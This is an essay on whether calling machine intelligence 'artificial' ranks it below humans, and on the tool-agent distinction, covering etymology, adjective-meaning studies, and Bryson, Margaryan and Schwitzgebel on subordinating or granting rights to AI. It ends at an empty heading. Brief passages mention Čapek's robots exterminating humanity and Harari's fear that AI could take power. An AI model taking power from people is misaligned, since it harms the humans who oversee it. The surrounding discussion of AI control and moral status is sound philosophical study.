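# The Word "Artificial" and the Tool-Agent Distinction in Thinking About AI Control

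## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, proving theorems or planning a trip. The name dates from 1955, and researchers have argued over it ever since. Some critics object to the word "artificial" because, they argue, it ranks a machine's intelligence below human intelligence. They say that people who accept this ranking go on to treat the machine as a tool, which they may control as they like and never hold responsible.

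Different writers supply different parts of this view. In *Stop Calling it Artificial Intelligence*, Worth holds that "artificial" suggests an inferior imitation of the real thing, like artificial turf or artificial banana flavouring. Terranova (2025) quotes the artist James Bridle, who writes that humans used their superiority in intelligence, as they themselves measured it, "to justify our dominance" over all other beings. Baria and Cross made a similar charge in 2021, which the linguist Bender (2025) cites in lecture slides on dehumanisation in AI. They argued that describing the brain as a computer rests on an older ideology that values people by how rational they seem and excuses the subjugation of those who seem less so.

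Put together and stated as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. "Artificial" means made by humans.
2. A made thing ranks below its maker.
3. So to call an intelligence artificial is to rank it below human intelligence.
4. Whatever ranks below humans is properly a tool.
5. People should control a tool, and a tool bears no responsibility for what it does.

Each step has some support. Makers usually decide what their products are for, and may scrap them. Almost everything people have manufactured so far has been a tool, and nobody holds a tool legally responsible for harm.

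But step 3 has a gap. If a made thing ranks below its maker, then AI ranks below humans whatever anyone calls it, so the name is irrelevant. Calling it "machine intelligence" would not change its rank, since people make machines too. The name matters only if people rank a machine lower when it is called "artificial" than they would rank the same machine under another label. That is a claim about psychology, and a person can accept it while denying that makers outrank what they make. The claim about tools does not depend on the name either, since an engineer who has never used the word "artificial" can still treat a program as a tool.

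### What "ranks below" can mean

Human superiority over machines can mean at least four things. The first is greater ability, meaning better performance at some task. *What Was Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, 2022) recounts how IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The victory gave Deep Blue no authority over him or over the engineers who built it. The second is greater authenticity, meaning being the real thing. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) gives the example of glass coloured to resemble sapphire. The glass is fake, but it may suit a stage costume better than the stone would. The third is rightful authority, the right to give orders. A referee may send off a footballer who plays far better than the referee ever did. The fourth is moral worth, the weight that a being's interests carry for its own sake. A newborn baby can do almost nothing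 but has as much moral worth as the surgeon who delivered it.

People easily move from one of these to another, and they did so before the field had its name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, answered a list of objections to the idea of thinking machines. One objection, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that machines that think would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. Turing traced it to a wish to believe that humans are superior, and best of all necessarily superior, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position." In this objection, superior thinking guarantees authority. Turing judged the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. People wished to keep machines in a lower place five years before anyone proposed a study of "artificial intelligence",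 so the wish cannot have come from the word.

Basing authority on ability is also risky for anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because it implies that a machine that outperforms its makers should command them. Anyone who thinks humans should direct very capable systems needs another justification, for instance that people will live with the results.

The five steps work only if "ranks below" keeps the same meaning throughout, which is hard to achieve. Worth's complaint is about authenticity, but a maker's claim over a product is about authority. The move to "tool" requires a lower rank in authority or moral worth. Lower authenticity isn't enough, because a fake sapphire is inferior as a sapphire, and that doesn't determine who may do what to whom.

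### How the name arose

*What is artificial about artificial intelligence* (Dekeyser and Whitehead) credits Turing with the term "machine intelligence", in a 1948 report. The name now in use came from John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College. In August 1955 he and three others asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on what they called the artificial intelligence problem. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The group hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

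They did not define "artificial", but they described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Nilsson (2010), an AI researcher and historian of the field, reproduces the passage. They used human behaviour as the standard and did not limit machines to anything less.

McCarthy explained the choice of words several times, always long afterwards. His *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) begins with an earlier volume of papers that he edited with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon feared seeming arrogant and ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence, so they called it *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian, and when the summer project needed a name, he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". Nilsson adds a second motive, also from McCarthy, concerning cybernetics, the study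 of feedback and control in animals and machines. It was then the best-known neighbouring field, led by Norbert Wiener. McCarthy thought its emphasis on analogue feedback misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener "as a guru" nor to have to argue with him.

McCarthy gave a shorter account of the name in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). "I had to call it something," he told Nilsson, adding that he vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before but had never managed to trace it. When Nilsson spoke of using computers to imitate intelligence, McCarthy objected to the verb. He said intelligence is the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

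Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues more critically that the phrase was a marketing term from the start, one that grouped unrelated problems, appealed to a funder and kept cybernetics at a distance. This is compatible with most of what McCarthy reported. It is also evidence against any plan to belittle the machines, since a grant applicant has good reason to make the goal sound grand.

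Some of the people at Dartmouth disliked the name "artificial intelligence". Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM, complained of the word "artificial" that it "makes you think there's something kind of phony about this". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought one of the few working programs, a theorem prover for logic, called their own work "complex information processing" for years. Simon later wrote that "artificial" had "a pejorative air". But he found "simulation of cognitive processes", another name his group had favoured, no better, because his dictionary defined "simulate" with words like "counterfeit" and "pretend". He concluded that it might be easier to cleanse the phrase "artificial intelligence" than to get rid of it. By Nilsson's account, Newell eventually told colleagues to cherish the name.

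Nothing in this record shows an intention to rank machines below people. However, McCarthy's explanations come decades after the event, and he warned in 1987 that he was relying on memory and that the job needed a historian. Simon, who was at the workshop, thought that the phrase came from MIT. Of these sources, only the proposal dates from the time, and it uses the word "simulate", which McCarthy might later have disputed. Still, the evidence is consistent. McCarthy chose the bolder name over the modest one, and the field's advocates went on, as Jansen describes, to promise an intelligence that would far surpass its slow-witted human makers. Assisting Intelligence's *A Brief History of the 'A' in AI* adds that "artificial" sounded heroic in the era of the artificial heart and the artificial satellite, though it is a guess that McCarthy had this in mind.

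What a coiner meant by a term does not determine what listeners hear in it. Even within the founding circle, Samuel heard "phony" in "artificial." Dekeyser and Whitehead argue that the word has come to mean non-human, which makes AI seem free of human failings and makes regulating it seem futile. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* argues that calling a thing even "artificially intelligent" hints that it is more than a tool, which it is not. Critics therefore disagree about whether the name lowers or raises people's view of machines. Each may be right about some audience, but none of them measured how any audience responds to the name.

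### Tool, agent, legal agent, AI agent

A tool serves the purposes of whoever uses it and has none of its own. A kitchen knife can cut bread or a finger, but it isn't trying to do either. Tools are only some of the things people make. Simon counts cattle as human artifacts because breeders shaped them to human ends, but a cow has purposes of its own, such as finding grass.

Philosophers use the word "agent" to mean a system that acts to achieve goals and adjusts its actions when circumstances change. Someone who walks to the baker's for bread, finds it shut and goes to the supermarket instead is an agent in this sense.

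Lawyers use "agent" in a different sense, for a person who acts for another, the principal, and whose authorised acts bind that principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law on the subject, both must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of asking someone to send a document by overnight mail, for at most $100, to arrive by ten in the morning. You have not said which courier to use, so the agent may reasonably pick one at $95 over the post office at $75. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the authority given and may owe you the extra $50. Riedl and Desai point out that software, unlike this agent, never agreed to anything.

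The industry uses "AI agent" to mean software in which a model plans and carries out steps with limited human approval. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) imagine a user who types a request to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora and has the trip reserved and paid for within the hour. A chatbot that only wrote the itinerary would leave the booking to the user. This difference can cost the user money. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

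The three senses of "agent" are easy to confuse. The booking software is an AI agent by definition. Whether it is an agent in the philosophers' sense depends on whether it has goals, which people dispute. It is not a legal agent, according to an apparent consensus that Kolt (2025) reports in *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt quotes the *Restatement*, which says that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, though a few scholars have argued otherwise. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) recalls their warning and uses "agenticness" for the technical property to set aside the philosophical question. Desai and Riedl describe calls in legal discussion to apply the legal and social sense of "agent" to software, and suspect that the phrase "software agents" encouraged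 those calls.

Confusing the senses of "agent" leads to bad arguments for opposite conclusions, because the word changes meaning partway through. One argument is that a product is an AI agent, so it is an agent and not a tool, and should answer for its acts as a human agent does. Another is that a program cannot be an agent in law, so it must be a mere tool with no goals.

Control is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop a system, as a driver can steer and brake a car. Whether people control something does not determine whether it is a tool or an agent. A car whose brakes have failed is still a tool, though nobody controls it. A legal agent has goals, but works under the principal's control and is liable for overstepping. The legal agent also undermines step 5, since it shows that the same party can be both controlled and responsible. Showing that an AI system is not a tool would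 therefore not show that people should stop controlling it.

Even "serves whoever uses it" needs care when applied to software that a company runs for a customer, because the program may have no purposes of its own and still serve someone other than the person who typed the request. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller.

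### Which evidence bears on which step

No single kind of evidence reaches all five steps.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| "Artificial" means made by humans | Dictionaries, and what the adjective does to different nouns |
| A made thing ranks below its maker | Philosophical argument and counterexamples |
| To call an intelligence artificial is to rank it lower | Experiments that change the name and keep the description of the machine the same |
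| Whatever ranks below humans is a tool | Formal accounts of agency, and observation of systems in use |
| People should control a tool, and it bears no responsibility | Arguments about safety, records of how people oversee deployed systems, experiments on blame, statutes and court rulings |

Legal rulings need the most caution. A court that treats a program as a company's tool may be deciding who pays an injured customer, which it can do without asking whether the program has goals.

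## What the word "artificial" means

The word "artificial" has two senses. In the made sense, it means produced by human design, whether or not the thing is genuine. In the imitation sense, it means resembling the genuine thing without being it. Artificial flowers fit both senses, since people make them and a silk rose only resembles a rose. Artificial light fits only the made sense, because a lamp gives off real light.

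Step 1 of the argument, that "artificial" means made by humans, uses the made sense of the word. Step 3, that calling an intelligence artificial ranks it below human intelligence, relies mostly on the imitation sense. Anyone who moves from step 1 to step 3 has to show that the word means the same thing in both.

### From skill to imitation

Worth holds that "artificial" inherently conveys distrust because it comes from "artifice", which he defines as a thing designed to trick others. The word's Latin roots have more favorable meanings. An article in the magazine *Critical Muslim* traces "artificial" to *artificialis*, "of or belonging to art", and then to *artifex*, a craftsman or master of an art. The related noun *artificium* could mean a work of art, a skill or a system, and "artisan" still connotes respect for skill.

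Within a few years, Shakespeare used "artificial" to mean both "skilled" and "feigned". In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena remembers how she and Hermia embroidered a flower together "like two artificial gods". In *Henry VI, Part 3*, the future Richard III boasts that he can wet his cheeks "with artificial tears". Audiences in the 1590s evidently knew both senses and could tell from context which he meant.

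Half a century later, Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651) by calling the state an "artificial man", of greater stature and strength than the natural one. Hobbes thought that citizens must obey it, so he was using "artificial" for something he ranked above natural people in both strength and authority.

By the twentieth century the suspicious sense had gained ground. The dictionary Simon consulted listed "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" among the synonyms of "artificial", and "honest" and "truthful" among its antonyms. He remarked that the language seems to reflect people's deep distrust of their own products. He declined to judge whether the distrust was deserved, and asked his readers to take the word neutrally, as "man-made". His own list of the features of artificial things keeps the two senses separate. Human beings always synthesise such things, which may, but need not, also imitate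 natural things while lacking their reality.

This history shows only that the word "artificial" need not imply distrust. It doesn't settle what speakers mean today, because meanings change. "Silly," for example, once meant "blessed" but is no longer a compliment. Worth's claim therefore has to rest on present usage.

### Artificial or synthetic

English has another word, "synthetic", for things that are both made and genuine. Simon calls a glass sapphire artificial, but he calls a factory-made gem synthetic if chemists cannot tell it from the natural stone.

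The philosopher John Haugeland applied this distinction to AI in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), suggesting that "synthetic intelligence" would be the more fitting name. An artificial diamond is a fake, but a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory rather than mined. As Haugeland understood the field, its researchers wanted machines that literally have minds, so their goal was synthetic intelligence. In a 1987 review of the book, McCarthy judged that Haugeland had got the "very idea" of AI essentially correct.

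The proposal removes the suggestion that the intelligence is fake and keeps the information about its origin. But while chemists can tell whether a stone is a diamond by examining its structure, there is no agreed analysis of what intelligence consists of. If a machine reaches the right answers by a process quite unlike human thought, people will disagree about whether its intelligence is synthetic or artificial, with no laboratory test to settle the question.

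The internal process may matter less for some activities than for others. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, gives the example of a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach. He argues that the computer really writes music rather than just simulating it, whether or not the result is good or sounds like Bach. A computer simulation of a storm, by contrast, doesn't get anyone wet. Whether people accept a capable machine as intelligent depends on whether they think intelligence is like composing or like the storm.

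Also, the word "synthetic" may not stop people from ranking machines lower. Synthetic diamonds sell for much less than mined ones, even to buyers who know they are real diamonds. People can accept that a manufactured thing is genuine and still value it less because of where it came from.

### Adjectives that cancel their nouns

Linguists test whether an adjective implies that something is not genuine by asking whether an *adjective noun* is still a *noun*.

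| Type of adjective | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subsective | Every *adjective noun* is a *noun* | A yellow flower is a flower |
| Privative | No *adjective noun* is a *noun* | A counterfeit banknote is not a banknote |
| Neither | Some are and some are not | An alleged criminal may or may not be a criminal |

In terms of sets, yellow flowers all lie inside the set of flowers, while counterfeit banknotes and banknotes have no members in common.

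The adjective "artificial" is not always privative, because artificial light is real light. If it always were, the meaning of the word alone would establish that no artificial intelligence could be intelligent, whatever the machine could do.

Some linguists doubt that any adjective is privative, or excludes things from the noun's category. Partee (2010), in *Privative Adjectives*, argues that even "fake" is subsective, meaning that it picks out some of the things the noun covers. Her evidence includes the ordinary question "Is that gun real or fake?" If "gun" covered only real guns, calling the object a gun would already answer the question. She proposes that "fake" makes listeners temporarily widen "gun" to include imitations, which "fake" then picks out. On this account, a person can say "artificial intelligence", even in the imitation sense, while using "intelligence" loosely, with no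 settled view on whether the machine has the real thing.

### What people say when asked

*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) compared language models with people on this kind of question. The human answers came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, who combined 102 nouns with 12 adjectives and discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 798 pairs. Linguists have traditionally classed six of the adjectives ("artificial", "counterfeit", "fake", "false", "former" and "knockoff") as privative and the other six, including "homemade", "illegal" and "useful", as subsective. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not" through "unsure" to "definitely yes", and each pair received 12 ratings.

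The traditional classes were a poor guide. No rater accepted a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill, but raters generally accepted a counterfeit watch as a watch, probably because a watch has to tell the time, which it can do with the wrong brand on its face, whereas a dollar bill has to come from the issuing authority. Even a seemingly harmless adjective can stop the noun from applying. Ratings for whether a homemade cat is a cat were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", presumably because some people pictured a stuffed toy. In the doctoral dissertation *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, Ross (2025) concludes that no special class of adjectives has this effect. For example, a stone lion is not a living lion, though "stone" hardly belongs in a class with "fake" and "counterfeit".

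Circumstances also affect people's answers. The researchers wrote two short stories for each of 28 pairs, one meant to make the thing count as genuine and one meant to rule it out. In one story, a band claims tax relief for a "fake concert" that never took place. In another, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a real band, which the guests enjoy. People gave the intended answer about 79% of the time. Without a story, they leaned towards "yes" in 57% of ratings for these pairs and towards "no" in 30%, although every pair contained a supposedly privative adjective.

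When asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, people tended to answer "probably yes". This counts against the strong form of step 3, which says that the adjective cancels the noun. It leaves room for a weaker form, since "probably yes" is more guarded than the answer people would give if asked whether a yellow flower is still a flower.

It is harder to say why the raters hesitated. They may have had doubts about the adjective, what counts as intelligence, or the particular programs they had used. "Artificial intelligence" is also a familiar name, and a person can answer from knowledge of the thing named without thinking about the adjective. Simon expected this, predicting that the phrase would in time become idiomatic enough to escape "cheap rhetoric". The result rests on 12 ratings, all from a study of English, so it indicates the typical answer reasonably well but is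 weak evidence of how opinions vary.

"Artificial" can mean "made by people" or "fake", and replacing it with "fake" shows the difference. A fake flower is much the same thing as an artificial flower, but a lamp gives off artificial light that is not fake. "Fake intelligence" would be a fair description of the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, but a poor one of Deep Blue, which computed its own moves with no one inside. So "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" does not simply mean "fake", even for someone who doubts that Deep Blue was intelligent.

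Most of the language models that Ross and colleagues tested were more confident than the people, and answered "definitely yes". The researchers took the most probable of the five ratings as each model's answer. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2, all since superseded, and the result is now of historical interest. It was never good evidence about what the word means to people, because even the best model reproduced the spread of human ratings for only about three quarters of the pairs, and the researchers suspected that training a model to be helpful might make it more likely to say yes.

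### Arguing from artificial turf

Worth's examples of artificial turf and banana flavouring could matter a lot if people understand new phrases by analogy with ones they already know. Someone who has learned that artificial turf is not grass might infer that artificial intelligence is not intelligence.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tested whether people reason by analogy in this way. For instance, someone could decide that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf by recalling that a counterfeit watch is a watch and that scarves and watches are both accessories. The researchers asked participants to find such analogies for 96 adjective-noun pairs and use them to rate the pairs. For several pairs, the ratings differed significantly from those of the original participants, who had received no advice on how to reason.

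The researchers also wrote a program that predicted people's ratings of a pair from their ratings of its closest known neighbours. They scored its predictions by their distance from the human ratings, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. On pairs absent from a large collection of web text, its best score was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the best language model. They concluded that analogy gives the right answer in many cases but cannot account for all, and that people probably also work out a phrase's meaning from its two words.

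Worth's analogies are therefore suggestive at best, and an opponent can choose others, such as artificial light, which is real light. A listener still has to decide what a thing needs to count as intelligent, just as the raters had to decide what a thing needs to count as a watch.

### The standard that "artificial" presupposes

Calling one kind of intelligence artificial implies that another kind is natural, or at least not artificial. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, argues that neither kind is well defined. Intelligence tests measure loosely related abilities, such as memory, reading and processing speed, and combine the results into one number. This encourages people to think of intelligence as a single property that a person has more or less of. They make a similar mistake when they speak of "AI" as one entity, though the name covers a loose collection of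 techniques.

If Dumouchel is right, no universal scale can rank both people and machines, so step 3 cannot be a claim about overall ability. The two can be compared only task by task. Machines will outperform people on many tasks, which Dumouchel thinks should surprise nobody. People build cranes because cranes can lift more than people can, and they would not have built computers that calculated as slowly and carelessly as people do. It is therefore normal for a tool to outperform its maker, and this gives no reason to stop calling it a tool.

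In 2019, Dumouchel could point to systems that each did one narrow thing, such as detecting cancer or recognising cats in pictures. A single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, so a comparison over a wide range of tasks is possible and worth making. But someone still has to decide how much each task should count before the comparison can produce a single rank.

### Critics who disagree about the direction

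Worth's larger complaint is that the word supports an illusion that humans are separate from the rest of nature and superior to it. He imagines people announcing an "artificial dam-building contest" to keep a beaver's dam of mud and sticks from competing with the Hoover Dam. Animals built both dams, and he thinks "artificial" serves to put humans in a category of their own.

Simon uses the word "artificial" without the illusion that humans have a special place outside nature. He writes that artifacts obey natural law like everything else, and that a ploughed field is as much a part of nature as an asphalt street. He calls a thing artificial if people have adapted it to their purposes, and in that respect a dam really does differ from a rockfall.

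In a 2016 comment on the essay, one of Worth's readers did draw the conclusion that the word is supposed to encourage. The reader called artificial intelligence "a cheap knock-off" and argued that machines can never exceed human intelligence because humans make them. Worth replied that computers were already working on problems that human brains could never handle alone. The reader's argument would apply just as well to "cognitive computing", the term Worth prefers, so the comment does not show that the word "artificial" led the reader to this view.

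Worth rejects "artificial" and the superiority he hears in it, but he still regards the machines as tools. "We're just building tools like we've always done," he writes. According to the five steps, people classify the machines this way because of the word.

Dekeyser and Whitehead worry that the word "artificial" makes machines seem more impressive than they are. They attribute this to people defining the word only by what it is not, which is natural or human. Once people see AI as neither, they lose sight of those who build the systems and keep rebuilding them, so regulation seems futile.

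To call a thing artificial in the made sense is to say that people made it, which is the fact Dekeyser and Whitehead fear the word conceals. A regulator can then ask which people made it. This partly answers their worry, which still applies to listeners who have forgotten the made sense and hear only "not human".

Dekeyser and Whitehead go further and argue that all intelligence is artificial, because people think with the help of language, writing and libraries. This stretches the word from "produced by human design" to "dependent on things that humans produced". A child who learns to read depends on an alphabet, but nobody designed the child's intelligence. In the stretched sense, "artificial" applies equally to people and machines, so calling either one artificial doesn't rank it below the other. They would like to replace "artificial intelligence" with "augmented intelligence", meaning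 a mixture in which humans and machines shape each other. They reject "machine intelligence" because it also separates people from technology.

### What a denial of genuineness leaves open

Even if a listener takes "artificial" to mean "imitation" and concludes that the machine's intelligence is not genuine, it does not follow that the machine has less authority or moral worth than a person.

Calling something fake denies it only what being real would have given it. A fake police officer may not arrest anyone, because the power of arrest comes with the office. Intelligence carries no such power, and beating Kasparov at chess gave Deep Blue no right to command him. If real intelligence confers no authority, a machine cannot lose authority because its intelligence is only an imitation.

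A fake police officer still has the full moral worth of a human being. So does a former president, who is no more a president than a counterfeit banknote is a banknote. Such adjectives rule out one description of a thing and leave open what else it is. The leafy sea dragon, a fish that hides by looking like seaweed, is fake seaweed, but that description doesn't tell us whether it can feel pain.

Some philosophers, most notably Kant, base moral worth on the capacity to reason. For them, it would matter a great deal if a machine only imitated reason, but they would have to examine the machine to find that out. The fact that a machine is artificial in the sense of being made does not show that it only imitates reason, and a speaker who calls it artificial in the sense of being an imitation has already assumed so.

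## Whether being made by humans implies being subordinate to them

Step 2 of the argument is that a made thing ranks below its maker, and step 4 is that whatever ranks below humans is properly a tool. Philosophers were discussing tools that work by themselves more than two thousand years before anyone called a machine's intelligence "artificial".

### Living tools and forced labour

In *Politics* (c. 350 BC), Aristotle divided the instruments people use into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the lookout is a living one. Aristotle called a slave a living possession or, in the translation quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2015), "a living tool". He then imagined tools that nobody had to operate. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre by themselves, he wrote, master craftsmen would not need servants, "nor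 masters slaves".

The look-out serves the pilot's purposes while he is on watch, but he also has purposes of his own, such as getting home. If a tool is a thing with no purposes of its own, then neither the look-out nor the slave is a tool, even though other people use them as tools. So the fact that people use a machine as a tool doesn't show that it is one.

Aristotle based his defense of slavery on differences in people's capacity to reason, not on who made them. He held that a natural slave can follow reasoning without possessing reason himself, and is therefore better off under a master. He thought birth was an unreliable basis for rank because good parents do not always have good children. He also admitted that some people enslaved by law or in war are not slaves by nature. His theory was badly wrong because he misjudged what the people he described could do.

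The word "robot" is much more closely tied to subordination than "artificial" is. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced it in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and *robot / android* (2025) traces it to *robota*, meaning forced labour, from a root meaning "slave". English writers had already used "robot" in the nineteenth century for the labour that serfs owed in Eastern Europe. In a 1933 newspaper article, translated in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), Čapek recalled that he had considered calling his "artificial workers" *Laboři* but found it too literal, and that his brother Josef suggested *Roboti*.

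In Čapek's *R.U.R. Rossum's Universal Robots*, a character named Domin explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, so the inventor left out everything that did not contribute directly to work. Domin says that robots are mechanically "more perfect than we are" and enormously intelligent, but have no soul. He ranks them above people in ability and below them in moral worth. The robots are servants because their makers wanted cheap labour, and they later exterminate every human but one.

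Within ten years, Londoners were calling automatic traffic signals "robots", as South Africans still do. The word comes from forced labour, but presumably neither group had that in mind when using it, so a name can lose its original association.

### The case for keeping machines subordinate

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not work at all. Colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. According to Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*, she wrote an academic paper about the experience, but it got little attention. She tried again under another title, and on her third attempt chose one that people would notice. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that robots should be "built, marketed and considered legally as slaves, not companion peers". She explained that she meant robots should be servants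 that people own, not that robots are people whom others may own.

Her argument has three main premises:

1. People design, manufacture, own and operate robots.
2. People determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it acquires its intelligence. It cannot mind serving unless someone builds it to mind.
3. Treating robots as persons harms people, because it uses up time and affection that other people need and lets those responsible for a machine's acts escape blame.

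To illustrate the third premise, Bryson describes an unstaffed railway station. It usually works well, but when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find you a taxi to the airport. The company has saved on wages, and it is now answerable only for the service a machine can provide.

The first premise cannot support much by itself. The law has at times allowed people to own other people, so owning something doesn't show that anyone should own it. The second premise is more important, and it is less secure than it was in 2010. Developers of language models choose a training process and then have to test the result to find out how it behaves. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) anticipated part of this objection, arguing that designers understand the principles of machine learning well enough to be responsible for what it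 produces, even if they cannot say what each part of a neural network means. That is a good reason to hold designers responsible, but it doesn't show that a trained system has only the goals its designers wanted.

Bryson later stopped using the line "robots should be slaves" in talks. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explained that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, so she thought the word would make it obvious that robots are not human. She came to realise that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

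In the same post, Bryson concedes that it would be unethical to own the workers in *R.U.R.* or the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, whom she regards as modified clones. This matters more for step 2 because the clones are manufactured, so she does not think that making something is enough to entitle people to own it. It must also lack the traits that would give it a moral claim on them.

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, defends the tool view on other grounds. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the writer Yuval Harari, who said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan replies that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. She concludes that AI should stay firmly under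 human control and serve human purposes. She also objects to calling AI a "collaborator", because she holds that collaboration requires partners of similar status.

Margaryan and Harari disagree partly because they set different standards for agency, and a machine could meet his without meeting hers. She also limits her argument with the word "currently", so she would need another reason to call a future machine a tool if it reflected on its own conduct. She quotes the Russian philosopher Berdyaev, who wrote in 1933 that technology has always been a means and never a goal in itself, but his claim describes only the technology that existed up to then, none of which could reflect on anything.

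Harari calls AI an agent as a warning, because he fears it could "take power away from us". So he and Margaryan both want people to stay in charge. Someone who decides that a machine is an agent may well want to control it more tightly than before.

Neither Bryson's nor Margaryan's argument for subordination relies on the word "artificial". Bryson defines a robot as an artificial entity that turns perception into action, but her argument would work just as well with "manufactured". Margaryan writes "AI" and draws no conclusion from the word "artificial".

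### What makers owe to what they make

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that making a being can increase what we owe it. They have in mind a hypothetical machine that can reason roughly as well as a human and feel joy and suffering as humans do. They assume that Honda's robot ASIMO has no such feelings.

Their main argument starts from the principle that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. They then claim that there could be an AI that did not differ from humans in any relevant way. Such an AI would therefore deserve moral consideration similar to a human's.

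Schwitzgebel and Garza use a thought experiment to challenge the idea that being artificial is itself a relevant difference. In their example, surgeons replace a small damaged part of a person's brain with an artificial part that does exactly the same job, and she keeps all of her rights. The surgeons could in principle repeat the operation until no natural parts were left, and she would not lose any rights at any stage. Critics can object that she would lose consciousness somewhere along the way. But then she would lose moral status because she was no longer conscious, and the artificial parts would matter only because they had ended her consciousness.

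Another argument, a moral version of step 2, is that a machine owes its makers for its existence. Suppose you build a human-like robot for $1,000 and spend $10 a month maintaining it. After two years, you decide you would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and you reply that it should be grateful for the time it has had.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son, raise him happily until his ninth birthday, and then kill him painlessly because they would rather buy a boat. The couple argue that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying for him until he was eighteen, and that he had eight good years. Nobody would accept this defence, because the boy's owing his existence to his parents doesn't entitle them to end it.

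Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that anyone who created such a machine would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. A designer might be able to set the machine's usual level of happiness, and would then be directly responsible for its suffering. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, take a similar view of artificial life, the field that models and synthesises living systems. They hold that a sufficiently sophisticated system would not deserve less moral concern just because we created it.

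Children are a counterexample to the idea that makers own what they make. Parents have authority over their children, but they are supposed to use it for the child's benefit, and it ends when the child grows up.

The comparison with parents is weaker when it comes to design. Parents cannot design a child who won't mind being abandoned, whereas Bryson argues that people can meet their obligations concerning machines by changing what they build. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the same power makes designers more responsible. The comparison shows that step 2 is false as a general rule about moral worth, but it applies only to things that have interests, so it gives a manufacturer no obligations to a toaster.

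Bryson answers that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". She wants manufacturers to back up a robot's memories continuously and give it a mass-produced body, so that nobody in a burning building would hesitate between saving the robot and saving a person. She also thinks it should not look human if that can be avoided. Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree, since they advise against building AIs whose moral status is unclear.

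The reply concerns what manufacturers should build. If a less careful manufacturer built a machine with interests, the reply would not entitle anyone to mistreat it, and Bryson agrees that people should not own such a being. She also assumes that designers can tell whether they have avoided building one. In her 2016 paper, she writes that we can stay agnostic about whether AI has experiences because we can avoid building systems that suffer, and that no existing system suffers. But someone who is agnostic about whether a machine has experiences cannot be sure that it isn't suffering.

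Another proposal is to build machines that have moral status and enjoy serving. The philosopher Petersen thinks that artificial people are possible, but denies that giving them menial work would just be a new form of slavery, since slaves are forced to work against their will and a machine designed to want the work would not be. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried about the temptation to build such machines. They want human-like AIs to be free to explore values other than the ones their makers gave them, and object to building one that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators. Designing a machine to want to serve may keep it from objecting, but doesn't show that it has no grounds to object.

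### Neither person nor thing

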